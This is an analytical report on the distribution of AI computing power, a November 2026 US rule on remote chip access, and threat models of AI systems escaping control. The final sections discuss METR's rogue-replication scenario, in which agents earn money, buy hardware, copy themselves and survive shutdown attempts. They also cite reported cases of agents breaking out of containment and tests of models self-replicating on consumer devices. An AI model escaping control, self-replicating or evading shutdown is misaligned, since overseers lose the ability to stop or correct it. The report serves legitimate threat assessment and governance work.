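The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

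### Many sites, few owners

The table lists three of the largest sites. The power figures cover only computing equipment and come from TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, published in early December 2026. The names of the owners and users come from a table by Epoch AI.

| Site | Power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's AI division, Cursor, Anthropic |
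| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the world's total has grown. Elon Musk says Colossus 2 will double its power within about 30 days. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, or roughly 3% of the world total.

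If Liang's figures are right, nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power was outside the large sites Epoch AI tracked in July, either in smaller data centers or in large ones it had not yet added. By November, Epoch AI was tracking 96 large sites, 76 of them in operation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its share came from chips it designed (*Who owns the world's compute?*).

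The chips are also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that China's share includes chips made there. It also puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

A fire at Colossus 2 could therefore destroy about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but five companies acting together could switch off about 70%. The US government could switch off a similar share on its own territory, and perhaps more through American companies' sites abroad.

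AI developers often run their models on chips owned by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon, Google, SpaceX and a smaller company, Fluidstack. If one of these companies cut off Anthropic's access, its models could keep running at the other sites with less capacity, though Anthropic itself could still shut them down everywhere.

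### Gaming cards, desktops and small servers

Epoch AI's figures cover Nvidia's and AMD's data-center GPUs and the AI chips of Google, Amazon and Huawei. They leave out gaming cards and desktop computers and do not separate small server owners from other customers, so the numbers in the second column below are assumptions. The first two numbers are probably too high.

| Hardware | Assumed amount | Needed to hold one copy of Kimi K3 | Copies |
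|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards with 32 GB | 5 million | At least 49 cards | Up to 100,000 |
| Desktops with 512 GB | 100,000 | 4 desktops | 25,000 |
| Servers with small owners | 1% of the world's AI computing power | 8 B300s or 32 H100s | 9,000 to 25,000 |

A chain of 49 cards linked over home internet connections would run each session of Kimi K3 at 0.4 tokens per second at most, so the cards are much better suited to small models. Five million cards could each run a separate copy of a model like Qwen3.8-27B.

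The cards' total computing power would be modest too. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's speed. Five million RTX 5090s would therefore have about as much computing power as a million H100s, slightly less than Colossus 2. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped twice that much computing power in a single quarter of 2026.

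The small servers are the most useful of the three because each could hold the complete model and run it at a normal speed, though they would have less than half the cards' computing power. Their actual number is uncertain. Epoch AI assigns "a significant minority" of the world's AI computing power to owners outside its main categories, but it doesn't say how much of that belongs to universities, small companies or individuals.

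### What volunteers have gathered before

Because most owners of suitable hardware would never lend it to a shared project, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power earlier projects had attracted.

The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, in which people donated computer time to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that rate, it would have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about enough to train a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3. About 4,000 H100s could match Folding@home's peak at the 30% efficiency Epoch AI assumes for training. This comparison somewhat overstates the H100s' relative performance, because simulating proteins requires more precise arithmetic than AI does.

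The other comparison is the Bitcoin network, which consists of specialized computers that people run to earn money. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost just under $30 billion to build, based on its roughly 943 units of capacity and a mining company's estimate of $30 million per unit. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion for some 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the money needed to build the Bitcoin network would buy about 600,000. Epoch AI estimates that a site of this size could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4 took.

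The Bitcoin figure measures how much people will invest when they expect a profit. Bitcoin mining chips cannot run AI models. The cost estimate comes from a professional operator that reports to investors. A decentralized AI network would probably need a comparable way to pay its members.

Existing training networks are much smaller. The largest active one that Epoch AI found was Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Epoch AI put a frontier data center at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times as much.

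The gap may be even larger. Covenant-72B's training rounds averaged 16.9 participants. If each had only the minimum of eight B200s, together they could in theory have performed at most about 6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, and real training is much slower than that. Either the participants had far more hardware than the minimum, or Epoch AI's figure for Templar is too high.

### The forecast for decentralized training

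According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall have grown about 5-fold. The gap between them would therefore shrink by a factor of four each year. It was about 1,000-fold at the end of 2025, so closing it would take

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which means mid-2031. Decentralized training would not reach that point this decade even if both trends continued, and Epoch AI doubts they will continue. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it expects decentralized networks could eventually train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as today's decentralized runs. It thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth.

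That seems too long. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Meanwhile, if the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, they would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ by mid-2031, a thousand times what a network of Bitcoin's value could manage now. Better chips would narrow that gap, but they would help the large companies too.

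Recent growth also looks slower than 20-fold. Covenant-72B used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, which finished more than a year earlier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are no reason to expect decentralized training to catch up sooner than Epoch AI forecasts.

Epoch AI points out that many of the world's AI chips may be idle for long periods, and that decentralized networks could use them. Networks may have become less likely to get these chips since then, because demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Owners who can easily rent out their chips have little reason to donate them.

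### Why equal computing power can run unequal numbers of agents

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but running a model also takes memory and fast links. Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100 because it has the same processor, but its memory is larger and faster. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 when running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

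The difference can be much greater for long sessions with a large model. The table uses specifications from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and assumes each server holds Kimi K2.5's 600 GB of weights. A session of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 GB of memory.

| Server | H100-equivalents | Memory | Left for sessions | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 | 640 GB | 40 GB | 5 |
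| 8 H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | 528 GB | 75 |
| 8 B200s | about 18 | 1,440 GB | 840 GB | 120 |

In practice, the H100 server probably couldn't fit any sessions, because the software also needs some memory. Its owner would have to link two servers or compress the model.

Agents also add traffic between machines. They return to the same long text repeatedly, so the system has to send each request to a machine that already holds the session's KV cache, or quickly move the cache to the machine handling the request. SemiAnalysis describes this as a problem for the whole system rather than for single chips.

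Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for these differences. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses the index and chip sales data to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips have more memory and better links.

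Artificial Analysis, a company, measures the same thing more directly. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once before they become too slow. The company reports the result per megawatt, since electricity often limits how many chips an operator can use.

Scattered hardware looks worse on measures like these than on computing power alone. A gaming card has a fifth of an H100's computing power and less than half of its memory, and it may be linked to other cards by a home connection that uploads at 60 Mbit/s. The links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are 120,000 times as fast.

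### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Some results depend on running many sessions at the same time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

Together, the agents worked for 880,000 hours. To do the same work, a single agent would need 100 years, the 48 sessions that one server ran in the Kimi K3 test would need two years, and a thousand agents would need about five weeks. These times assume that the work divides perfectly. Some steps have to wait for others, and a large group might duplicate a lot of work, so a small group might lose less time than these figures suggest.

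The run doesn't prove that the problem required 10,000 agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which would have given the agents a head start. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

OpenAI has not published the size of its model, but Kimi K3 can give a rough idea of the hardware such a run might need. The table shows three ways to run 10,000 Kimi K3 sessions. The last column shows how long each would take to generate as much text as the data-center servers generate in 88 hours.

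| Hardware | Amount | Speed per session | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight GB300s | 209 servers | 11 tokens per second | 88 hours |
| Groups of four Mac Studios with 512 GB | 40,000 computers | 14.7 tokens per second | 66 hours |
| Chains of 55 gaming cards with 32 GB | About 17,000 cards | Less than 0.4 tokens per second | Nearly 4 months |

The Macs' speed was measured on a compressed copy of the model and excludes the time the model spends reading its input, so a real project would take much longer. At the price of Ziskind's machines, the Macs would cost $640 million. The estimate for the gaming cards is also a best case, assuming that each chain of cards runs 32 sessions of 200,000 tokens each and never breaks, that computing takes no time, and that a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the next card.

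The 209 servers would draw about 3 megawatts, a quarter of a percent of what Colossus 2 uses. Hyperstack's price for one copy of Kimi K3 was $64 an hour, so running 209 copies for 88 hours would cost about $1.2 million. This assumes each copy could serve as many sessions as the GB300 server did. Faster agents would need more hardware, and so might OpenAI's model, which may be larger than Kimi K3.

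These servers can be in different buildings, because agents can work together by exchanging text, which an ordinary internet connection handles easily. If small owners together had 1% of the world's AI computing power in servers of this kind, they could run hundreds of thousands of Kimi K3 sessions at once. A group of 209 owners with one server each could run 10,000 agents almost as fast as a single data center, and losing one owner would remove only about 48 agents. The group would still need a program to hand out tasks and collect results, and whoever ran that program could stop the project unless others kept a working copy.

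## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Small owners could keep Kimi K3 running, but they could not easily train its successor, which would take far more chips. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, has relied partly on chips it rents outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals, and its effect on Moonshot should show how much the developer of a leading open model depends on data centers it doesn't own.

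### What the rule requires

US export controls long covered the shipment of advanced chips but not their rental. The law firm Wiley explains the background in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that the controls did not apply to computing power provided over the internet, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best accelerators could therefore remotely use those located in another country.

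The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

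The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a license before switching them to large-scale use by Chinese customers. Data centers that already had Chinese customers using chips at that scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they face restrictions on future chip purchases.

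According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A covered American chip remains covered when it is built into a foreign-made server.

A separate requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipping advanced chips to these countries now requires a license even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files regular reports.

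### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in export controls:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. For chips that work at several precisions, the highest result counts. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60,000 units, so 200 of them reach the threshold.

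Two hundred GB300s are a lot of hardware for running a model. They would make 25 servers, each with a full copy of Kimi K3. SGLang's developers measured 48 coding sessions per server, and at that rate the 25 servers could run 1,200 sessions at once.

It is much more restrictive for training. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. At 30% efficiency, 750 H100s would need 16 months, not counting the experiments that precede such a run.

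The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", so a company couldn't avoid it by renting just under the limit at each of several linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train a model together with a method like DiLoCo could well fit that description. Separate copies of a finished model don't need such links, so splitting rentals across sites would work better for running a model than for training one.

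### What Moonshot could lose

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, which fits the usual six-month gap.

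Doubling the time between releases would make Moonshot's newest flagship six months old on average instead of three. If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months. But with less computing power for experiments, each model might also be further behind at release.

A complete loss of access is the worst case. BIS could grant licenses, and the rule allows rentals below the threshold. Moonshot may also get more chips in China. The estimate is an expectation relayed by anonymous people, and Moonshot may have an interest in how people see the rule's effects.

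The Business Times reports that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that American companies' better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the release, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. A slower release schedule would therefore not be clear evidence of the effect of chips, because Chinese developers are losing access to American models' answers at the same time.

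The extent of Moonshot's use of restricted chips is disputed. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules. Stan's *White House* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. According to Wiley, export controls before the new rule did not bar data centers from offering remote access, so renting time on the servers was legally different from buying them. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

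### What the rule does not reach

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on which model the chips run. This makes a large difference for an open-weight model.

| Use of the chips | Effect of the remote-access requirement |
|---|---|
| Moonshot trains a new model on 5,000 H100s rented abroad | License needed |
| Moonshot runs its own chat service on the same chips | License needed |
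| Moonshot rents 100 H100s at a data center with no other Chinese customers | Below the threshold |
| An American hosting company runs Kimi K3 for American customers | Not covered |
| A university runs a downloaded copy on its own server | Not covered |

The companies that host K3 can therefore keep serving it to customers outside the listed countries. If Moonshot hired one of them to run Moonshot's own service at scale, the rule would probably apply, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly.

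The rule does not restrict model weights either. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that the government never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the removed parts include the export-control category for model weights.

Hosts still have to follow the developer's license. For Kimi K2, Moonshot allowed commercial use but required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Terms like these do not let a developer shut down a host that complies. Moonshot could attach stricter terms to a future model, but people who already had an older model could keep using it under the license they received.

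The hosting companies are a more practical weak point because most of them are American, but the US government would need a different legal measure to make them stop offering K3.

Cutting Moonshot off could make K3 slightly cheaper to run elsewhere. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. Citing the Liquid Compute index, it says the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. At the lower price, the eight B300s that can hold K3 cost about $58 an hour. The drop may have other causes, and a few weeks of prices are not enough to identify a trend.

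### Why computing power can be governed

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are a more practical target than data or algorithms for governments that want to influence AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while computing power has four properties that make it easier to control. It is detectable, because large training runs need big buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a physical product, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and compare their speeds. Finally, a few companies dominate the chip supply chain.

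Data centers are easy to find, but it is hard to tell who is using them. According to a New York Times report mentioned in The Business Times, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center owned by YTL. Satellite images of the building could not have shown that Alibaba was the customer. The rule therefore requires suppliers and data centers to check who owns and controls their customers, and it depends on them doing this honestly and well.

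Even an operator that knows its customer may not know what the customer is running on the chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Those systems can run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so enforcing the exemption may require evidence about the software as well as the hardware.

Access to chips is easier to control when they are rented than when they are sold. A data center can close a customer's account in minutes, while a government has little hope of recovering a chip already smuggled into China. But BIS has less influence over a foreign data center that already has its chips and does not plan to buy more, because the threat of future export restrictions matters less to it.

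Excluding Moonshot also doesn't exclude the models it has already released.

The TPP formula gives regulators a clear numerical limit, but like H100-equivalents it ignores memory and the links between chips, so the same limit can allow very different numbers of agents. TPP is a better measure for training, where arithmetic matters more, though memory and links still affect how much of the chips' speed a developer can use.

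Few companies supply these chips, and Nvidia's position among them gives the United States influence far beyond its own territory. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A warning from a single supplier can reach much of the industry. This holds only as long as buyers have no good alternative, and China has been trying to build one.

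### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei's AI chips are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's in China. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's data center in Horinger with Colossus 2 implies that the Huawei site has about 77,000 H100-equivalents, if Colossus 2 grew as Epoch AI expected. That is roughly a hundred times the rule's threshold, and in theory enough to complete the 16-month training run described above in about five days.

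The theoretical figure is far from what Moonshot could do in practice. It assumes that the company could use the whole site and that Huawei's chips would be as efficient as Nvidia's, even though Moonshot might have to adapt the software. Other companies also want those chips, which are already counted in China's small share of the world's computing power. If domestic chips could easily replace rented ones, Moonshot would have little reason to expect its release schedule to slow by half.

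Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier. SGLang's configuration for running Kimi K3 on Huawei's cards needs only 32 of them, a small fraction of the number at a site like Horinger, though SGLang's developers had not finished verifying it. The rule is therefore very unlikely to prevent Moonshot from running K3 inside China, but it could limit how many customers the company serves.

The US government also wants to slow the production of substitutes. Some Chinese companies design AI chips and have factories outside China make or package them. The rule leaves the manufacturers fewer ways to show that such chips fall outside the strictest controls. It has much less influence over chips made entirely in China.

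Developers can also try to reduce the number of chips they need. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, each such improvement will let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on that power will restrict them less. American developers can also use better designs, and they have more chips to run them on.

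### Support, criticism and what happens next

BIS argues that advanced models could help China develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says the rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. The idea has support in Congress, where the House passed a Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

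In the same month, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on direct exports of certain chips to China. The bureau now reviews each application for these chips individually instead of presuming that it will refuse. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips abroad might therefore replace some of them by importing the less restricted ones.

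BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and this process has drawn some criticism. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider objecting to the threshold and to the way the rule adds up linked data centers. Operators with several sites may have to separate their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

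The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* predicts severe effects on China's developers. That may prove right for their next models, but by early December there had been little time to observe any effect on training. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise it. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get licenses, so Moonshot may not know for some time how much of its overseas computing power it will keep.

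## METR's scenario of a model living outside the data centers

The US chip rule puts pressure on suppliers, data centers and customers, who can lose money or a license. A model that ran without any owner's consent would be harder to control this way. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The paper considers whether future AI agents could get their own hardware, install more copies of themselves and keep running while people tried to stop them.

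Parts of METR's scenario have already happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue behavior. AI agents have already done two of them, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of the systems meant to contain them. The best-known case is an attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The other two kinds, full escape (the subject of METR's scenario) and infiltrating an organization as an insider, remain hypothetical.

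### Four premises

METR's argument depends on four premises:

1. The weights of a capable model get outside its developer's control.
2. Agents running on those weights earn money.
3. They turn the money into computing power and run more copies of themselves.
4. They keep enough of that hardware running when companies and governments try to shut them down.

METR had described most of these abilities a year earlier, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". The paper's definition does not require a model to escape from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal the weights.

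METR's 2024 assessment found no decisive barrier to the scenario, but the researchers disagreed about whether such a population of agents would ever pass 10,000 H100-equivalents. Both the finding and the disagreement reflect the hardware and defenses of 2024.

The first premise already holds for some strong models, such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download. For a closed model, it would hold only after a theft or a serious security failure.

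The second premise requires a lot of money in total but little per agent. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per H100 per hour, 10,000 H100s cost $175 million a year. Eight B300s cost about $58 an hour in late November, and a server of that kind ran 48 coding sessions of K3 at once. Each agent would therefore have to earn about $1.20 an hour to cover the cost of the server.

Even that could be difficult with honest work, because rogue agents would compete with agents that businesses run legally. Moonshot charges about 60 cents for the output that one of those sessions generates in an hour, plus a fee for input. Competition should push the price of routine AI work toward the cost of the computing, leaving rogue agents little or no profit to grow on. Crime might pay better, but it would give police and banks a reason to look for the agents.

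### What 10,000 H100-equivalents could run

The table compares Kimi K3 with Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one gaming card. Each row totals about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and speeds are in tokens per second for each session.

| Hardware | K3 sessions | K3 speed | Qwen sessions | Qwen speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 servers with eight B300s each | 27,000 | 11 | 160,000 | Up to 31 |
| 10,000 H100s | 15,000 | Not measured | 80,000 | Up to 50 |
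| 50,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards | 29,000 | Less than 0.4 | 100,000 | Up to 64 |

The K3 figures rest on these assumptions:

- Every B300 server runs 48 sessions, as in the test by SGLang's developers.
- Every group of 32 H100s also runs 48. There is memory for more, but slower links between servers might hold them back.
- The gaming cards form chains of 55 over the internet, with 32 sessions per chain and a delay of 50 milliseconds between cards.

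For Qwen, each chip holds its own 4-bit copy of the model, and each session has 100,000 tokens of text, which take up 6.6 GB of memory. The software sets aside a tenth of the memory on data-center chips and 2 GB on gaming cards. The Qwen speeds are upper limits based on memory bandwidth and exclude the time spent reading input. No row includes spare machines.

Even the lowest K3 figure is higher than the 10,000 agents OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem, although OpenAI's model was probably stronger. The type of hardware matters far more for K3 than for Qwen. The gaming cards would generate less than 4% as much K3 text as the B300 servers, but they suit Qwen about as well as data-center chips do. The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for a small model like Qwen, though Qwen is probably about a year behind the frontier. For K3, the premise requires hundreds of expensive servers.

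Ten thousand H100-equivalents also make up a much smaller share of the world's computing power than when METR published its assessment. The share was 0.02% to 0.03% by mid-2026, down from about 0.10% to 0.15% if total computing power had been growing 2.6-fold a year.

### What METR and Anthropic have found since

In a late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still listed rogue replication as one of its two key threat models. The other was AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would be capable of rogue replication within six months, if progress stayed on trend.

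The judgment relied partly on the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was about 2 hours and 40 minutes. METR's deliberately aggressive projection was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which it still considered too short for rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that rogue replication would require completing tasks that take weeks.

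METR's other reason was that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Evading police and fraud investigators would involve much more complex operations and require far more reliability.

The first reason soon weakened. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) says that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as the results are easy to check. They are still significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents, the abilities that the fourth premise depends on most.

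In 2026, METR has most closely studied the danger from agents inside AI companies, on hardware that a single company controls. With access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In September, its president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

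Researchers at Anthropic have studied the opposite extreme, a model that spreads without any data-center hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap consumer devices. In their tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level on this task by the end of 2026.

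Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests were simplified and lacked some security steps. The tests are therefore better evidence that small models can handle the technical work than that they could get past real defenses. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a population to grow more slowly than computer worms do, taking days to double.

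### Keeping chips away from rogue agents

One objection to METR's scenario is that governments and chip companies could deny rogue agents most of the world's hardware. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, a defender of the scenario accepted this and argued only that eliminating the agents completely would be hard. The chip totals support his argument, because denying the agents 99.9% of the world's AI computing power would still leave them 30,000 to 45,000 H100-equivalents, several times METR's threshold.

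Skeptics in the same debate replied that a population of agents becomes easier to find as it grows, because more agents need more money and hardware and leave more traces. Defenders of the scenario pointed to hacker networks and insurgencies, which governments have often contained but seldom wiped out.

A simple formula shows what the outcome depends on. If the agents add a share g to their hardware each month and then lose a share f of it to seizures and closed accounts, the amount after one month is

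N_new = N × (1 + g) × (1 − f)

Suppose g, the monthly growth rate before losses, is 20%. With no losses, growing from 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents takes about two years. If the agents lose 10% a month, it takes five years, and at about 17% they stop growing. Nobody has measured either rate, which may be why METR's researchers agreed that there was no decisive barrier but disagreed about the size.

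If the skeptics are right, f also rises as the population grows, so growth stops at the size where gains equal losses. Defenders of computer systems could then keep the population smaller by detecting machines faster, even if they never found them all.

### Competing with companies that have more hardware

Lawful developers would have far more computing power than rogue agents. Colossus 2 alone was due to reach 110 times METR's threshold in July. To stay near the frontier, rogue agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with a tiny fraction of the chips and while people hunted them. Skeptics conclude that the models companies deploy are the greater danger, since there are many more of them and some do very sensitive work.

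A rogue population could still matter without catching up. If governments and companies agreed to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, the rogue agents would not be bound by the agreement. A skeptic in the debate argued that a world capable of such a slowdown could also suppress rogue agents. This argument is only partly convincing, because a slowdown mainly has to cover a few companies with known addresses. Another participant replied that suppression would reduce the risk without removing it, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

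Five years of slow growth would also leave a population that still ran K3 far out of date. 10,000 H100-equivalents would have enough computing power to train a model of K3's size in about five weeks, under the same assumptions as for the 750 H100s at the US rule's threshold. But the weights and the optimizer's numbers would take up at least 16.8 TB, as much memory as 59 B300s have. A scattered population of eight-chip servers could not use DiLoCo, which needs a full copy of the model in every group of chips. The agents would have to bring dozens of chips together at each site, or split the model's layers over the internet at a scale far beyond anything Pluralis has done.

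Switching to a newer open-weight model would be much easier and would keep the agents perhaps six to ten months behind the frontier. However, the new model might have different goals. The population of agents could continue after the original model had been replaced.

### Training without an off switch

METR's scenario starts with a model that has already been trained. Other researchers worry that people could train models on networks that nobody can turn off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute hardware and how many locations the hardware is in.

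| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical | Decentralized (INTELLECT-1) |

A decentralized run, by their definition, differs from a distributed run in having no central organization that can stop it. INTELLECT-1 only partly fits the definition, because Prime Intellect decided who could participate.

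Kryś and colleagues list four risks. Powerful models could spread to more people, and training could become harder to detect. Developers could use "compute structuring", dividing a training run among several cloud providers to stay below a legal threshold. The fourth risk is losing "shutdownability", the ability to stop a dangerous model's training or use. They argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself remove this ability, because running the model at scale still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large clusters. But a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate themselves, might remove it.

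The evidence for their claims varies a lot, and some of it has changed since July 2025.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One company can train a model in several data centers | Demonstrated with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 |
| Many parties can train a model over the internet | Demonstrated with 10 billion parameters by 2025, and with 72 billion since |
| Decentralized networks could rival leading developers | Projection; startups aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B is about as good as a 2023 model |
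| Developers could split runs to avoid legal thresholds | Technically feasible, but Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely it is |
| A network with no central control could train or run a model | Projection; no training system had fully achieved this by July 2025, and Covenant-72B still relied on a validator and a storage company |

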